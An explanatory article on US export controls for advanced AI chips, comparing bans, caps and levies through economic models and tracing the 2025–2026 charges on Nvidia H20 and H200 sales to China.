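# Export levies versus export bans on advanced AI chips

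## AI chips, export controls and the choice between a price and a limit

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on which foreign buyers may obtain the processors that train and run artificial intelligence systems, how many they may obtain, and on what terms. The United States has applied such controls to its most powerful chips since October 2022, chiefly to keep them from China. A government can ban the sales, limit their number, or add a charge to the price and let buyers decide how many to buy. In an idealised market, the limit and the charge have the same effect on exports, so a case for preferring one has to rest on how the real chip trade differs from that ideal.

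### AI chips and their makers

For export control, an AI chip is a data-centre processor for AI work. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for games. AI systems spend much of their computing time multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU does many of those multiplications at once.

American companies design the leading AI chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported that Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design. Its American rivals AMD and Intel have since come closer on performance, but Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, judged the gain too small to weaken Nvidia's dominance. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on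 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon and which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A government with leverage over Nvidia, TSMC or ASML has leverage over most of the world's supply, and American rules extend to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

### Why governments control compute

Developers produce an AI model by combining data, algorithms and processing power, which the field calls compute. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is the easiest of the three to govern. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip is a physical object, so whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide, since 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors draw more than 25 megawatts,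 not counting cooling.

Officials can also count chips and grade them. American regulators use a score called total processing performance, equal to 2 × M × b, where M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 300 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, the main threshold in the American rules.

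Chip export policy matters mainly because chips have so far limited what AI developers can build. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, and performance improved fairly predictably as compute grew. Running the trained models for millions of users takes even more chips than training them.

The link is looser than those figures suggest, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware and some narrow models with dangerous uses need little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls do not provide the means to enforce them. Enforcement depends on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted party from renting equivalent power in the cloud.

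### The harms at issue

Governments that restrict chip exports fear the spread of several kinds of dangerous capabilities. The United States first focused on military use. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the founding rule of the present controls, was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. It cites Chinese use of advanced computing in military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, as well as in surveillance of citizens. Misuse by smaller groups became a more prominent concern later. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) warns of help with chemical or biological weapons and of powerful offensive cyber operations. The worry that a rival state will catch up underlies both concerns. The Congressional Research Service's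 *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the controls as an effort to sustain the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities.

These harms depend on chips in different ways. A state that wants to train and deploy frontier models needs a great many chips, so a smaller national total slows it down. A group that wants to misuse a model somebody else has trained may need only a few dozen, based on Sastry and colleagues' rough estimate for running a single copy. Cutting the national total from 600,000 chips to 300,000 does little to stop that group, because the risk depends on who has the chips.

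### Bans, caps and levies

A ban allows no exports to a destination. A licensing policy of near-certain refusal also works as a ban. Under the 2022 rule, for example, BIS reviewed most applications to ship advanced chips to China with a "presumption of denial". A cap limits the quantity exported, so a ban is a cap of zero. In January 2025 BIS set caps above zero for many countries. It gave each country an allocation of chips and said it would presume approval of applications until the country reached its allocation, then deny them.

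A licence is official permission for an export. Licensing is more a way to apply the other instruments than an alternative to them, because officials can refuse every application, approve applications up to a limit, or require payment for approval.

An export levy is any charge required for an export to go ahead, whatever its legal name. An ad valorem levy is a percentage of the value of the goods, such as the 15 per cent, and later 25 per cent, that the US government has sought on certain chip sales to China. A per-unit levy is an amount charged per chip or per unit of computing performance. A licence fee is a charge tied to the grant of an export licence, and officials can calculate it in any of these ways.

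The choice of base matters more for chips than for most goods because chips improve quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work, doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices took about five years to double. A fixed levy per chip therefore halves, per unit of compute, in under a year and a half. A levy set as a percentage of the price erodes more slowly, but performance per dollar still grew by 41 per cent a year, so the charge per unit of compute halves about every two years. A cap on the number of chips also loosens over time, since each year's chips carry more compute than the last. Basing the levy or cap on computing performance avoids this problem.

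### Why a cap and a levy can come to the same thing

Suppose that buyers in one country would take a million chips a year if chips were free, and that every $1,000 on the price puts them off 20,000 chips. With quantity Q in thousands of chips and price P in thousands of dollars, demand is

Q = 1,000 − 20P.

Suppose also that many competing sellers can supply any number of chips at $20,000 each, including a normal profit. (All these numbers are invented.) With no controls, competition holds the price at $20,000 and buyers purchase 600,000 chips.

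Now the government caps exports at 300,000 chips. Buyers bid against one another until the price reaches $35,000, where they want exactly 300,000. A levy of $15,000 per chip has the same result. Sellers still need $20,000, so buyers pay $35,000 and sales fall to 300,000 without a cap. For any cap of Q thousand chips, up to 600,000, the matching levy is 30 − Q/20 thousand dollars per chip.

| Exports allowed under the cap | Price the buyer pays | Levy per chip with the same result | Levy as a share of the buyer's price | Total scarcity value |
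|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (no control) | $20,000 | none | 0% | none |
| 450,000 | $27,500 | $7,500 | 27% | $3.4 billion |
| 300,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 | 43% | $4.5 billion |
| 150,000 | $42,500 | $22,500 | 53% | $3.4 billion |
| 0 (ban) | no sales | $30,000 or more | 60% or more | none |

The $30,000 levy in the bottom row has the same effect as a ban because it raises the price to $50,000, at which nobody buys.

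*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, gives the general form of this result. Weitzman imagined a planner who knows the benefit B(q) and the cost C(q) of every quantity q of some good. The best quantity q\* is the one at which the next unit adds as much benefit as cost, B′(q\*) = C′(q\*). The planner can order q\* directly, or announce a price equal to C′(q\*) and let profit-seeking producers choose q\*. With perfect knowledge, Weitzman wrote, there is "a formal identity between the use of prices and quantities". For chips, the relevant cost includes the marginal harm, which is the security damage done by one more exported chip. If that harm is $15,000 at 300,000 chips, and the planner counts the gains of both buyers and sellers, a cap of 300,000 and a levy of $15,000 are equally right.

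### Who receives the scarcity value

At 300,000 exports, each chip sells for $15,000 more than it costs to supply, or $4.5 billion in all. A levy sends this money to the government, while a cap leaves it with whoever holds the right to trade, in which case economists call it a quota rent. If officials give chipmakers the export licences for free, the chipmakers charge $35,000 per chip and keep the extra $15,000. Macmillan's *Export Quotas*, a chapter from a trade textbook, likewise explains that the exporting country as a whole gains or loses equally under an export quota or an export tariff, but the quota leaves firms with the money that the tariff would have sent to the treasury.

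Officials could instead give the permits to foreign buyers, who would then pay $20,000 for a chip worth $35,000 to them. If the government auctioned the permits and received their full price, it would collect the whole rent. LibreTexts' *Import Quota* notes that, for imports, a quota sold this way is equivalent to a per-unit tariff. Under a ban, no one can lawfully collect the scarcity value, although a chip that reaches the country anyway may sell for up to $50,000 there.

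On these assumptions, a levy and a cap that allow the same exports have the same effect on security, but a chipmaker should strongly prefer the cap if its licences are free.

### What the equivalence assumes

The table works only if the government knows the demand curve. If it does not, a levy fixes the price but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap fixes the quantity but leaves the price uncertain. Demand must also be smooth. Weitzman noted in passing that without the usual curvature assumptions there may be no price that supports a given quantity, and AI clusters could be an example. If a developer's second 50,000 chips are worth more to it than its first 50,000, because they complete a cluster large enough for an ambitious training run, then no levy will make it buy only 50,000. It will buy all 100,000 or none, whereas a cap can hold it at 50,000.

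The example also assumes many sellers, but in this market one company makes most of the sales. With the same demand and costs, a single seller would maximise its profit by charging $35,000 and selling 300,000 chips even without controls, so a cap of 300,000 would change nothing. A levy of $15,000 would lead it to raise its price to $42,500 and halve its exports to 150,000. Any cap low enough to reduce exports still has a matching levy, but it differs from the one in the competitive table, and officials who used that table would cut exports far more than they meant to. Market power also changes who gets the rent. Krishna (1989), in *The case of the vanishing revenues*, found that a country auctioning licences to import from a foreign monopolist may raise no money. In the example, a permit to buy chips would be worth nothing because the seller already charges $35,000.

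Evasion also complicates the comparison. Under both the cap of 300,000 and the levy of $15,000, a chip sells at the destination for $15,000 more than it costs to supply, and smugglers can profit from the difference. If smuggled chips get through, the official number understates how many arrive. The two instruments are then equivalent only if smugglers find them equally easy to evade.

The buyers in the example are also interchangeable, but real buyers pose different risks. A levy allocates chips to those who will pay most, as does a cap with resalable permits. If a weapons laboratory outbids a hospital, total exports still meet the target but do more harm than intended. A single levy or cap could be right for the average buyer and badly wrong for the few who account for most of the danger.

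The last assumption is that the government wants only to reduce harm. In the last column of the table, the scarcity value rises to $4.5 billion and then falls to zero at the ban. An official who relied on levy revenue would therefore have a reason to stop at 300,000 chips even if security called for exporting none. The same official would have no such reason under a cap with free licences. This assumption is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because its failure would not show up in the demand curve.

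### American chip controls before August 2025

Until August 2025, the United States restricted AI chip exports with limits and charged no levy. The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical but had a data rate of 400 gigabytes a second. BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia released the slower H20. In December 2024, BIS added country-wide controls for China on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three groups: the United States and 18 close partners with free access, most other countries under allocations, and a last group, including China,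 Russia and North Korea, under a presumption of denial. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that by 2025 the best chip available in the United States had 3.54 times the processing performance of the best chip exportable under the 2022 thresholds, and 23.6 times that of the best chip exportable under the January 2025 thresholds.

These rules restricted the quality of chips that China could buy but not the quantity. A Chinese buyer could import as many H20s as Nvidia would sell, and so partly make up for each chip's lower performance. The caps on other countries were never enforced. BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the requirements due to take effect on 15 May. H20 sales to China stopped in April 2025, when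 the US government began to require a licence for them. In July the government assured Nvidia that sales could resume, and in August it granted the licences on terms that gave it a share of the proceeds.

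## The American charge on chip sales to China, 2025 to 2026

The United States has twice let chipmakers sell AI chips to China in return for a share of the money. The first charge, 15 per cent of the revenue from chips such as Nvidia's H20, raised nothing from Nvidia. The second was a 25 per cent tariff on the more powerful H200 and AMD's MI325X. It raised at most about $820 million from Nvidia, which had stopped shipping by the end of November 2026. Throughout, American licences restricted these sales and the Chinese government discouraged its own companies from buying.

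### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip in China. The Decoder reported that Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s there before the requirement took effect, in the quarter that ended that month, and had to forgo another $2.5 billion of planned shipments. These figures are the best available measure of Chinese demand for the chip without a charge, although some buyers may have been stocking up in case of a ban.

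When licences came in August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies hoping to sell sensitive technology to China. But no rule required the companies to pay. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had an "expectation" of 15 per cent and "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement" (Fortune, 2025).

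Fortune also reported that Nvidia estimated it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter if the two governments settled their differences. A 15 per cent share of that would have been $300 million to $750 million. But the large orders never came, and H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. The company blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

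The government's 15 per cent share of $50 million would have been $7.5 million. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees in December 2026 that the company had never paid the proposed share on the few H20s it shipped, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), a Reuters report. Because Nvidia shipped the chips without paying, the share was never an export levy in practice.

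### Case-by-case licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 per cent of the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later testified that he had bargained the rate down from 50 per cent. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the newer Blackwell chips remained banned. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the H200 was still a significant step up from what Chinese buyers could get at home.

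On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the conditions. The applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export. CNAS adds that exporters must certify that military-linked and blacklisted organisations will not get access.

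The rule also caps shipments of each chip model to China at half the number that customers have bought for use in the United States. CNAS calculated the limit using sales estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, and CNAS assumed that 85 per cent, or 1.7 million, went to American users. China could therefore buy 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brought the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would produce less than half as much in 2026, the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, but this figure averages two forecasts, one of which was more than double the other.

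This cap loosens much less than most as chips improve, because it applies to each model separately and American buyers had mostly moved on from the H200. It would rise substantially only if BIS allowed exports of newer models or ignored its own limit. BIS could do either, because the administration kept the discretion to change the rule or approve exports above the cap. CNAS therefore described the rule as a statement of current policy.

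CNAS also doubted that any exporter could credibly certify that American supply would not suffer. The H200 needs the same TSMC production process and packaging as Blackwell, and TSMC's chief executive had called advanced capacity "about three times short" of demand. Two of the main makers of high-bandwidth memory had already committed their 2026 output. The certification requirement might have stopped every sale if BIS had applied it strictly. BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips by May, so it evidently applied the requirement more loosely.

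### An import tariff that works as an export levy

Trump imposed the 25 per cent charge separately from the BIS rule, signing Proclamation 11002 a day later under Section 232, the law that lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), puts a 25 per cent ad valorem duty on imports of certain advanced chips from 15 January 2026. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* gives the H200 and MI325X as examples. CNAS found that only these two chips fell under both the tariff and the new licensing policy.

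The body of the proclamation does not mention China, and its stated aim is to encourage domestic manufacturing. It becomes a charge on sales to China only in combination with the BIS rule:

1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip sold to a Chinese buyer would not normally enter the United States. The testing requirement forces the exporter to bring it there.
2. The importer owes 25 per cent when the chip arrives. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups and public bodies, and for consumer and industrial uses outside data centres. A chip on its way to China fits none of these exemptions.
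3. An importer who sends goods abroad again can often reclaim the duty, through a refund known as drawback. Clause 6 of the proclamation rules this out.
4. The exporter ships the tested chip to China under its BIS licence, and the government keeps the duty.

The ban on refunds is essential because Nvidia could otherwise use drawback to recover most or all of the duty on export. EY (2026) alerted importers to the ban, and a law firm writing in the National Law Review advised companies that import chips for re-export to China to plan for both the duty and the licence conditions. CNAS suggested that routing the chips through the United States might be a way around the constitutional bar on export taxes.

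The proclamation's wording may exempt chips that pass through foreign trade zones, which are sites on American soil where firms can store or process foreign goods without formally entering them into the American market. The duty applies to goods "entered for consumption", the customs term for goods that make that formal entry. The proclamation fixes the duty status of covered chips when they are admitted to a zone, but the duty is still due only on entry for consumption. A chip that a laboratory tested inside a zone and the exporter then shipped abroad might therefore escape the charge, unless customs officials or the licence terms prevented it. Nvidia nevertheless expected to pay the tariff on every H200 it shipped under the programme.

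The duty applies to the goods' value at import, although politicians and journalists have generally described it as a quarter of the revenue from Chinese sales. The body of the proclamation has no special rule for calculating that value. American customs officials normally start from the price paid for the goods when they were sold for export to the United States, which may be well below the price a Chinese customer pays Nvidia.

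The 25 per cent rate gives only a rough idea of how heavy the levy was. Suppose a chip sells in China for $30,000 before duty (these prices are invented). If customs officials value it at $30,000, the duty is $7,500. If Nvidia adds all of that to the price, the customer pays $37,500 and the government gets 20 per cent of it, whereas a 25 per cent share of revenue would be $9,375. If officials instead accept the $8,000 that Nvidia pays its manufacturers as the chip's value, the duty is only $2,000, or less than 7 per cent of $30,000.

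### Approvals, import permits and shipments

Beijing also restricted imports of the chips. CNAS reported in January that Chinese customs authorities had told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary and discussed exemptions for research. Beijing published no ban, which left the restriction easy to relax or tighten. CNAS thought the ambiguity might serve several purposes, including leverage before a summit with Trump and continued growth for domestic chipmakers such as Huawei.

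The US government granted Nvidia its first H200 licence in February 2026. That month Nvidia told investors that its forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China.

Approvals then grew much faster than sales. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, across 21 applications. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Defense Department has identified all four companies as having ties to the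 Chinese military.

The total is very close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, but may be so by coincidence. Cameron reports that nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, well under the 850,000 that CNAS thought the cap allowed. That leaves about 300,000 MI325Xs, whereas CNAS's figures imply a cap on that chip equivalent to only about 41,000 H200s. AMD may have sold far more in the United States than CNAS believed, or BIS may have approved more than it expected anyone to ship. Some of the approved chips may also have been for Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

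Few chips had shipped by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). BIS had by then approved around ten Chinese firms as buyers. In August Beijing began to let in some chips under its own import licences, granted case by case. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received the first deliveries (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

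The first H200 sales appeared in Nvidia's results for the quarter to 26 July. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) put them at less than 1 per cent of $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or below $890 million. In the same quarter Nvidia received $7.88 billion from direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong. That figure covers all of its products, including gaming chips, and may include goods delivered outside China and Hong Kong. The H200s accounted for at most 11 per cent of it, and the tariff did not apply to most of what Nvidia sold to Chinese companies.

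In August, Nvidia again left Chinese data-centre computing sales out of its forecast, but this time it did make some. Kress told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. Adding the most that Nvidia could have sold in the previous quarter gives about 110,000, less than a fifth of the H200s that BIS had approved.

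Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) noted that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that the company had excluded these sales from its next forecast. Three days later, a spokesperson confirmed that shipments had stopped despite the earlier approvals.

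### How much money the charge raised

Neither Nvidia nor the government appears to have published the amount of duty collected on H200s. The sales figures set an upper limit on that amount, assuming customs officials valued each chip at its full sale price.

| Period | Chips and charge | Nvidia's sales | Most the charge could raise | Known receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter, as estimated in August 2025 | H20, 15% | $2 billion to $5 billion | $300 million to $750 million | not applicable |
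| August to October 2025 | H20, 15% | about $50 million | $7.5 million | none |
| May to July 2026 | H200, 25% | under $890 million | about $220 million | no published figure |
| August to October 2026 | H200 and other licensed Hopper products, 25% | $2.4 billion | $600 million | no published figure |

The actual receipts could be far lower. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter to 25 October, so the cost of its products was about a quarter of its sales. If Hopper chips had the same margin and customs officials valued them at cost, the duty on $2.4 billion of sales would be about $150 million. The true figure could be anywhere between this and the higher estimate, plus any duty on AMD's exports.

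Even the upper limit of $600 million is within the range that Nvidia's estimate had implied a year earlier, for a slower chip at a lower rate. Only one quarter came close to the top of that range, and the programme then stopped. The $2.4 billion was only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter. Huang told lawmakers in December that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year. A 25 per cent charge on all of that would raise $25 billion, but only if both governments allowed the sales and buyers still wanted the chips at the higher price.

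### What the sales reveal about demand

Nvidia's quarterly H20 sales fell by 99 per cent, from $4.6 billion before the licence requirement to about $50 million after the government asked for its 15 per cent. Nvidia never paid the charge, so it probably did not cause the fall. The political dispute and the growth of Chinese competitors are more plausible causes. The figures are therefore weak evidence that a levy almost destroys demand.

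The H200 figures are also hard to use for measuring how demand responds to a levy. That requires some variation in the rate and buyers who can choose how many chips to buy at the resulting price. The H200 had a single rate from the start, and its buyers could not choose freely because they needed American approval, which by Nvidia's account took more than half a year, and then Beijing's permission.

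In the invented market from the previous section, a levy of $15,000 per chip cut sales to 300,000. Suppose the government adds a cap of 150,000. Buyers bid the price up to $42,500, which is $22,500 above the cost of supply. The government takes $15,000 of the difference and the holders of export licences keep $7,500. Under a cap this tight, the levy only moves money from chipmakers to the government, so sales would stay at 150,000 if the government raised the levy to $20,000 or abolished it. An observer would learn the size of the cap but nothing about the effect of the levy.

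Shipments stayed far below the number BIS approved, so American licences were probably not the tightest limit by the autumn. Beijing's permits are a more likely cause of the shortfall. Weak demand at the taxed price is also possible, since by then the H200 was two generations old and Chinese alternatives were improving. Nothing published so far distinguishes between these explanations.

The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell may overstate demand, even though the companies presumably knew about the 25 per cent charge when they applied. The request is well above the 2 million H200s that Nvidia had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A company that expects officials to cut its request has a reason to ask for too much, and it loses little if a licence goes unused.

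According to Teter, Huang warned Trump that a 25 per cent fee would make the sales unviable. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of chips in a quarter under that fee. A nominal rate of 25 per cent therefore did not amount to a ban, though the evidence for this is weaker if the duty was charged on a low customs value.

### The arrangement in December 2026

The licensing policy remained in place after the shipments ended. On 20 November a BIS spokesperson still described the January rule as the basis for H200 decisions, and Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary. The administration had moved that week to block Chinese companies' remote access to the newest chips.

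Congress was less satisfied. Huang, who had resigned in November and since returned as chief executive, testified to House members on 1 December that Nvidia would have liked a lower rate but had accepted 25 per cent. Asked about a possible future sale of Blackwell chips, he said the company would "of course comply" with the same charge. Two days later, members of both parties on the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible diversion of chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

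Teter's interview, which the House committees released on 7 December, added some detail on how the H200 conditions came about. At Kessler's request, Teter had helped negotiate them and had sent drafts to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Chinese companies proposed edits, which Teter passed on to American officials. Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China to confirm that authorised users had the delivered chips. Gooding reported in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* that the Republican chairs of the two committees responded by calling for stronger export controls.

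## Who pays a levy and how far it reduces sales

Cameron reported that President Trump asked for a 50 per cent levy on the H200 and Jensen Huang offered 15 before they settled on 25. The effect on exports depends mostly on what Nvidia gives up when it exports a chip. Raising the levy from 15 to 50 per cent might cut sales by less than a tenth if Nvidia gives up only the cost of making the chip, but it could end exports if Nvidia gives up a sale to an American customer.

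### How a seller with market power divides a levy

Pass-through is the share of a levy that reaches the buyer as a higher price. It depends on how buyers and sellers respond to price. It is the same whether the buyer or the seller pays the levy, because a buyer who has to pay it will offer the seller less. Economists have known this about competitive markets since the nineteenth century, and *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) extended it to monopolies. In the first section's example, a $15,000 levy raised the price by the full $15,000 when many sellers competed, but by only $7,500 when there was a single seller.

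The algebra behind that half is short. Let buyers take q chips at a price P = A − Bq, where A is the price at which the keenest buyer drops out. Each chip costs the seller c, and the government charges a per-unit levy t. The seller's profit is

(A − Bq − c − t) × q,

which is largest when q = (A − c − t)/2B. The price is then P = (A + c + t)/2, so every extra dollar of levy adds 50 cents to it. The seller absorbs the other 50 cents because passing it on would lose too many sales that are still profitable.

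Pass-through is one half only when demand is a straight line. For a monopolist with constant unit cost, Weyl and Fabinger's pass-through formula reduces to 1/(1 + k), where k describes the curvature of demand. A straight line has k = 1, which gives one half. If demand has a constant elasticity e, meaning that a 1 per cent price rise always cuts sales by e per cent, then k = −1/e and pass-through exceeds 100 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, a levy of $1 raises the price by $2.

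An ad valorem levy works differently. If the government takes a fraction r of the price, the seller's profit is

(1 − r)Pq − cq = (1 − r) × [P − c/(1 − r)] × q.

The factor (1 − r) at the front shrinks the profit but does not change which price is best. The rest is the profit of a seller who pays no levy and has a unit cost of c/(1 − r). *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition* (Adachi and Fabinger, 2017) gives the effective cost for a firm that pays both a per-unit charge t and a percentage levy r as (t + c)/(1 − r). A percentage levy therefore changes the seller's best price only by magnifying its costs, so a seller with very low costs has little reason to change its price.

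### When chips are plentiful

Suppose that Chinese buyers would take a million chips a year if chips were free and none at $60,000, and that a chip costs $6,000 to make. These numbers are again invented. Without a levy, a single seller charges $33,000 and sells 450,000 chips. A 25 per cent levy raises the seller's effective cost per chip from $6,000 to $8,000. The seller then charges $34,000 and sells 433,000 chips, about 4 per cent fewer.

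The government collects $8,500 per chip, of which buyers pay $1,000 through the higher price. In total, the government receives $3.68 billion, the seller's profit falls by $3.70 billion, and buyers are worse off by $0.44 billion. This fits Weyl and Fabinger's general result that a monopolist bears all of a small tax and buyers suffer a loss in addition to that.

Such a levy is close to a tax on profit. A true profit tax of 25 per cent would leave the price and the number of sales unchanged, since the price that maximises profit also maximises three-quarters of profit. The levy has some effect only because the seller cannot deduct the $6,000 cost of making the chip.

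A fixed charge of $8,500 per chip would cut sales by 16 per cent, four times as much as a percentage levy that collects the same sum on each chip. The percentage levy discourages the seller from raising its price because it would then owe more per chip, whereas the fixed charge stays the same at any price. A government taxing a monopolist should therefore prefer a percentage levy if it mainly wants revenue and a fixed charge if it mainly wants fewer exports.

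### When chips are scarce

Now suppose that factories are working at full capacity and that Nvidia could sell any chip it exports to an American customer for $30,000 instead. Making the chip is profitable either way, so the production cost doesn't affect the choice between exporting it and selling it at home. Each export costs Nvidia a $30,000 American sale. Without a levy, Nvidia charges Chinese buyers $45,000 and sells them 250,000 chips. With a 25 per cent levy, its effective cost rises to $40,000, the price rises to $50,000, and exports fall by a third to 167,000.

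| Levy as a share of the buyer's price | Price if chips are plentiful | Fall in exports | Price if chips are scarce | Fall in exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $33,000 | none | $45,000 | none |
| 15% | $33,500 | 2% | $47,600 | 18% |
| 25% | $34,000 | 4% | $50,000 | 33% |
| 50% | $36,000 | 11% | no sales | 100% |

Nvidia sells domestic customers the 83,000 chips that no longer go to China, and total output stays the same because factory capacity still limits it. This helps a government that wants to stay ahead of China in two ways, since Chinese developers lose the chips and its own developers get them. But a levy on exports to one country does nothing for a government that wants fewer advanced chips in the world, or slower AI development everywhere, until it discourages chipmakers from adding capacity.

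### How scarce the chips are

There is little evidence on which case applies, and some of it conflicts. CNAS doubted that Nvidia could export H200s without reducing American supply, because H200s use the same factory capacity as Blackwell chips.

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, disagrees in *Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He notes that TSMC makes the H200 on its 5-to-4-nanometre process and Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, on its 3-nanometre process. Vera Rubin also uses different packaging and a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory. Howell concludes that Nvidia has no practical way to turn production of one chip into production of the other.

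Both accounts could be right about manufacturing the processors. Making an H200 may displace a Blackwell chip but not a Vera Rubin, in which case the trade-off fades as American customers move to the newer generation. Howell's case is weaker on packaging and memory. The article says that TSMC will have to restructure and expand its packaging capacity for Vera Rubin, and that Nvidia is giving newer designs priority. Nvidia would probably not need to set priorities unless its products competed for some of the same resources. Given time, memory makers can presumably also convert some production from the older generation to the newer one.

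A levy works differently on chips that Nvidia has already made. In August 2026 the company was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia has already spent the money to make these chips, so the cost of exporting one is whatever another customer would pay for it. If no one else wanted them, this cost, c, would be zero, and so would c/(1 − r). A percentage levy would then not change the price or sales, even at 50 per cent.

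The effect of a 25 per cent levy may have varied considerably within 2026. It would have done little to reduce sales of stockpiled chips that had few other buyers, but considerably more to discourage Nvidia from using scarce factory time to make new H200s for China.

### What Chinese buyers are willing to pay

When Trump first allowed H200 sales to China, Chinese companies ordered more than two million of the chips at roughly $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to demand full upfront payment for H200 GPUs from China customers*. Those orders were worth about $54 billion. Finviz's *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market* reports that Nvidia asked TSMC to add capacity from the second quarter of 2026 to close the gap.

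If the orders reflected real demand, Nvidia could have raised its price and still sold all 700,000 chips from stock, because other customers would have replaced those who dropped out. In that situation, a levy doesn't reduce sales until it pushes orders below the available stock. But buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, and these buyers were also waiting for permission from Beijing. Chinese regulators had asked some of them to pause while officials decided how many domestic chips a company should have to buy with each H200. Such a requirement would act as a second levy, because buyers would have to buy chips they might not want.

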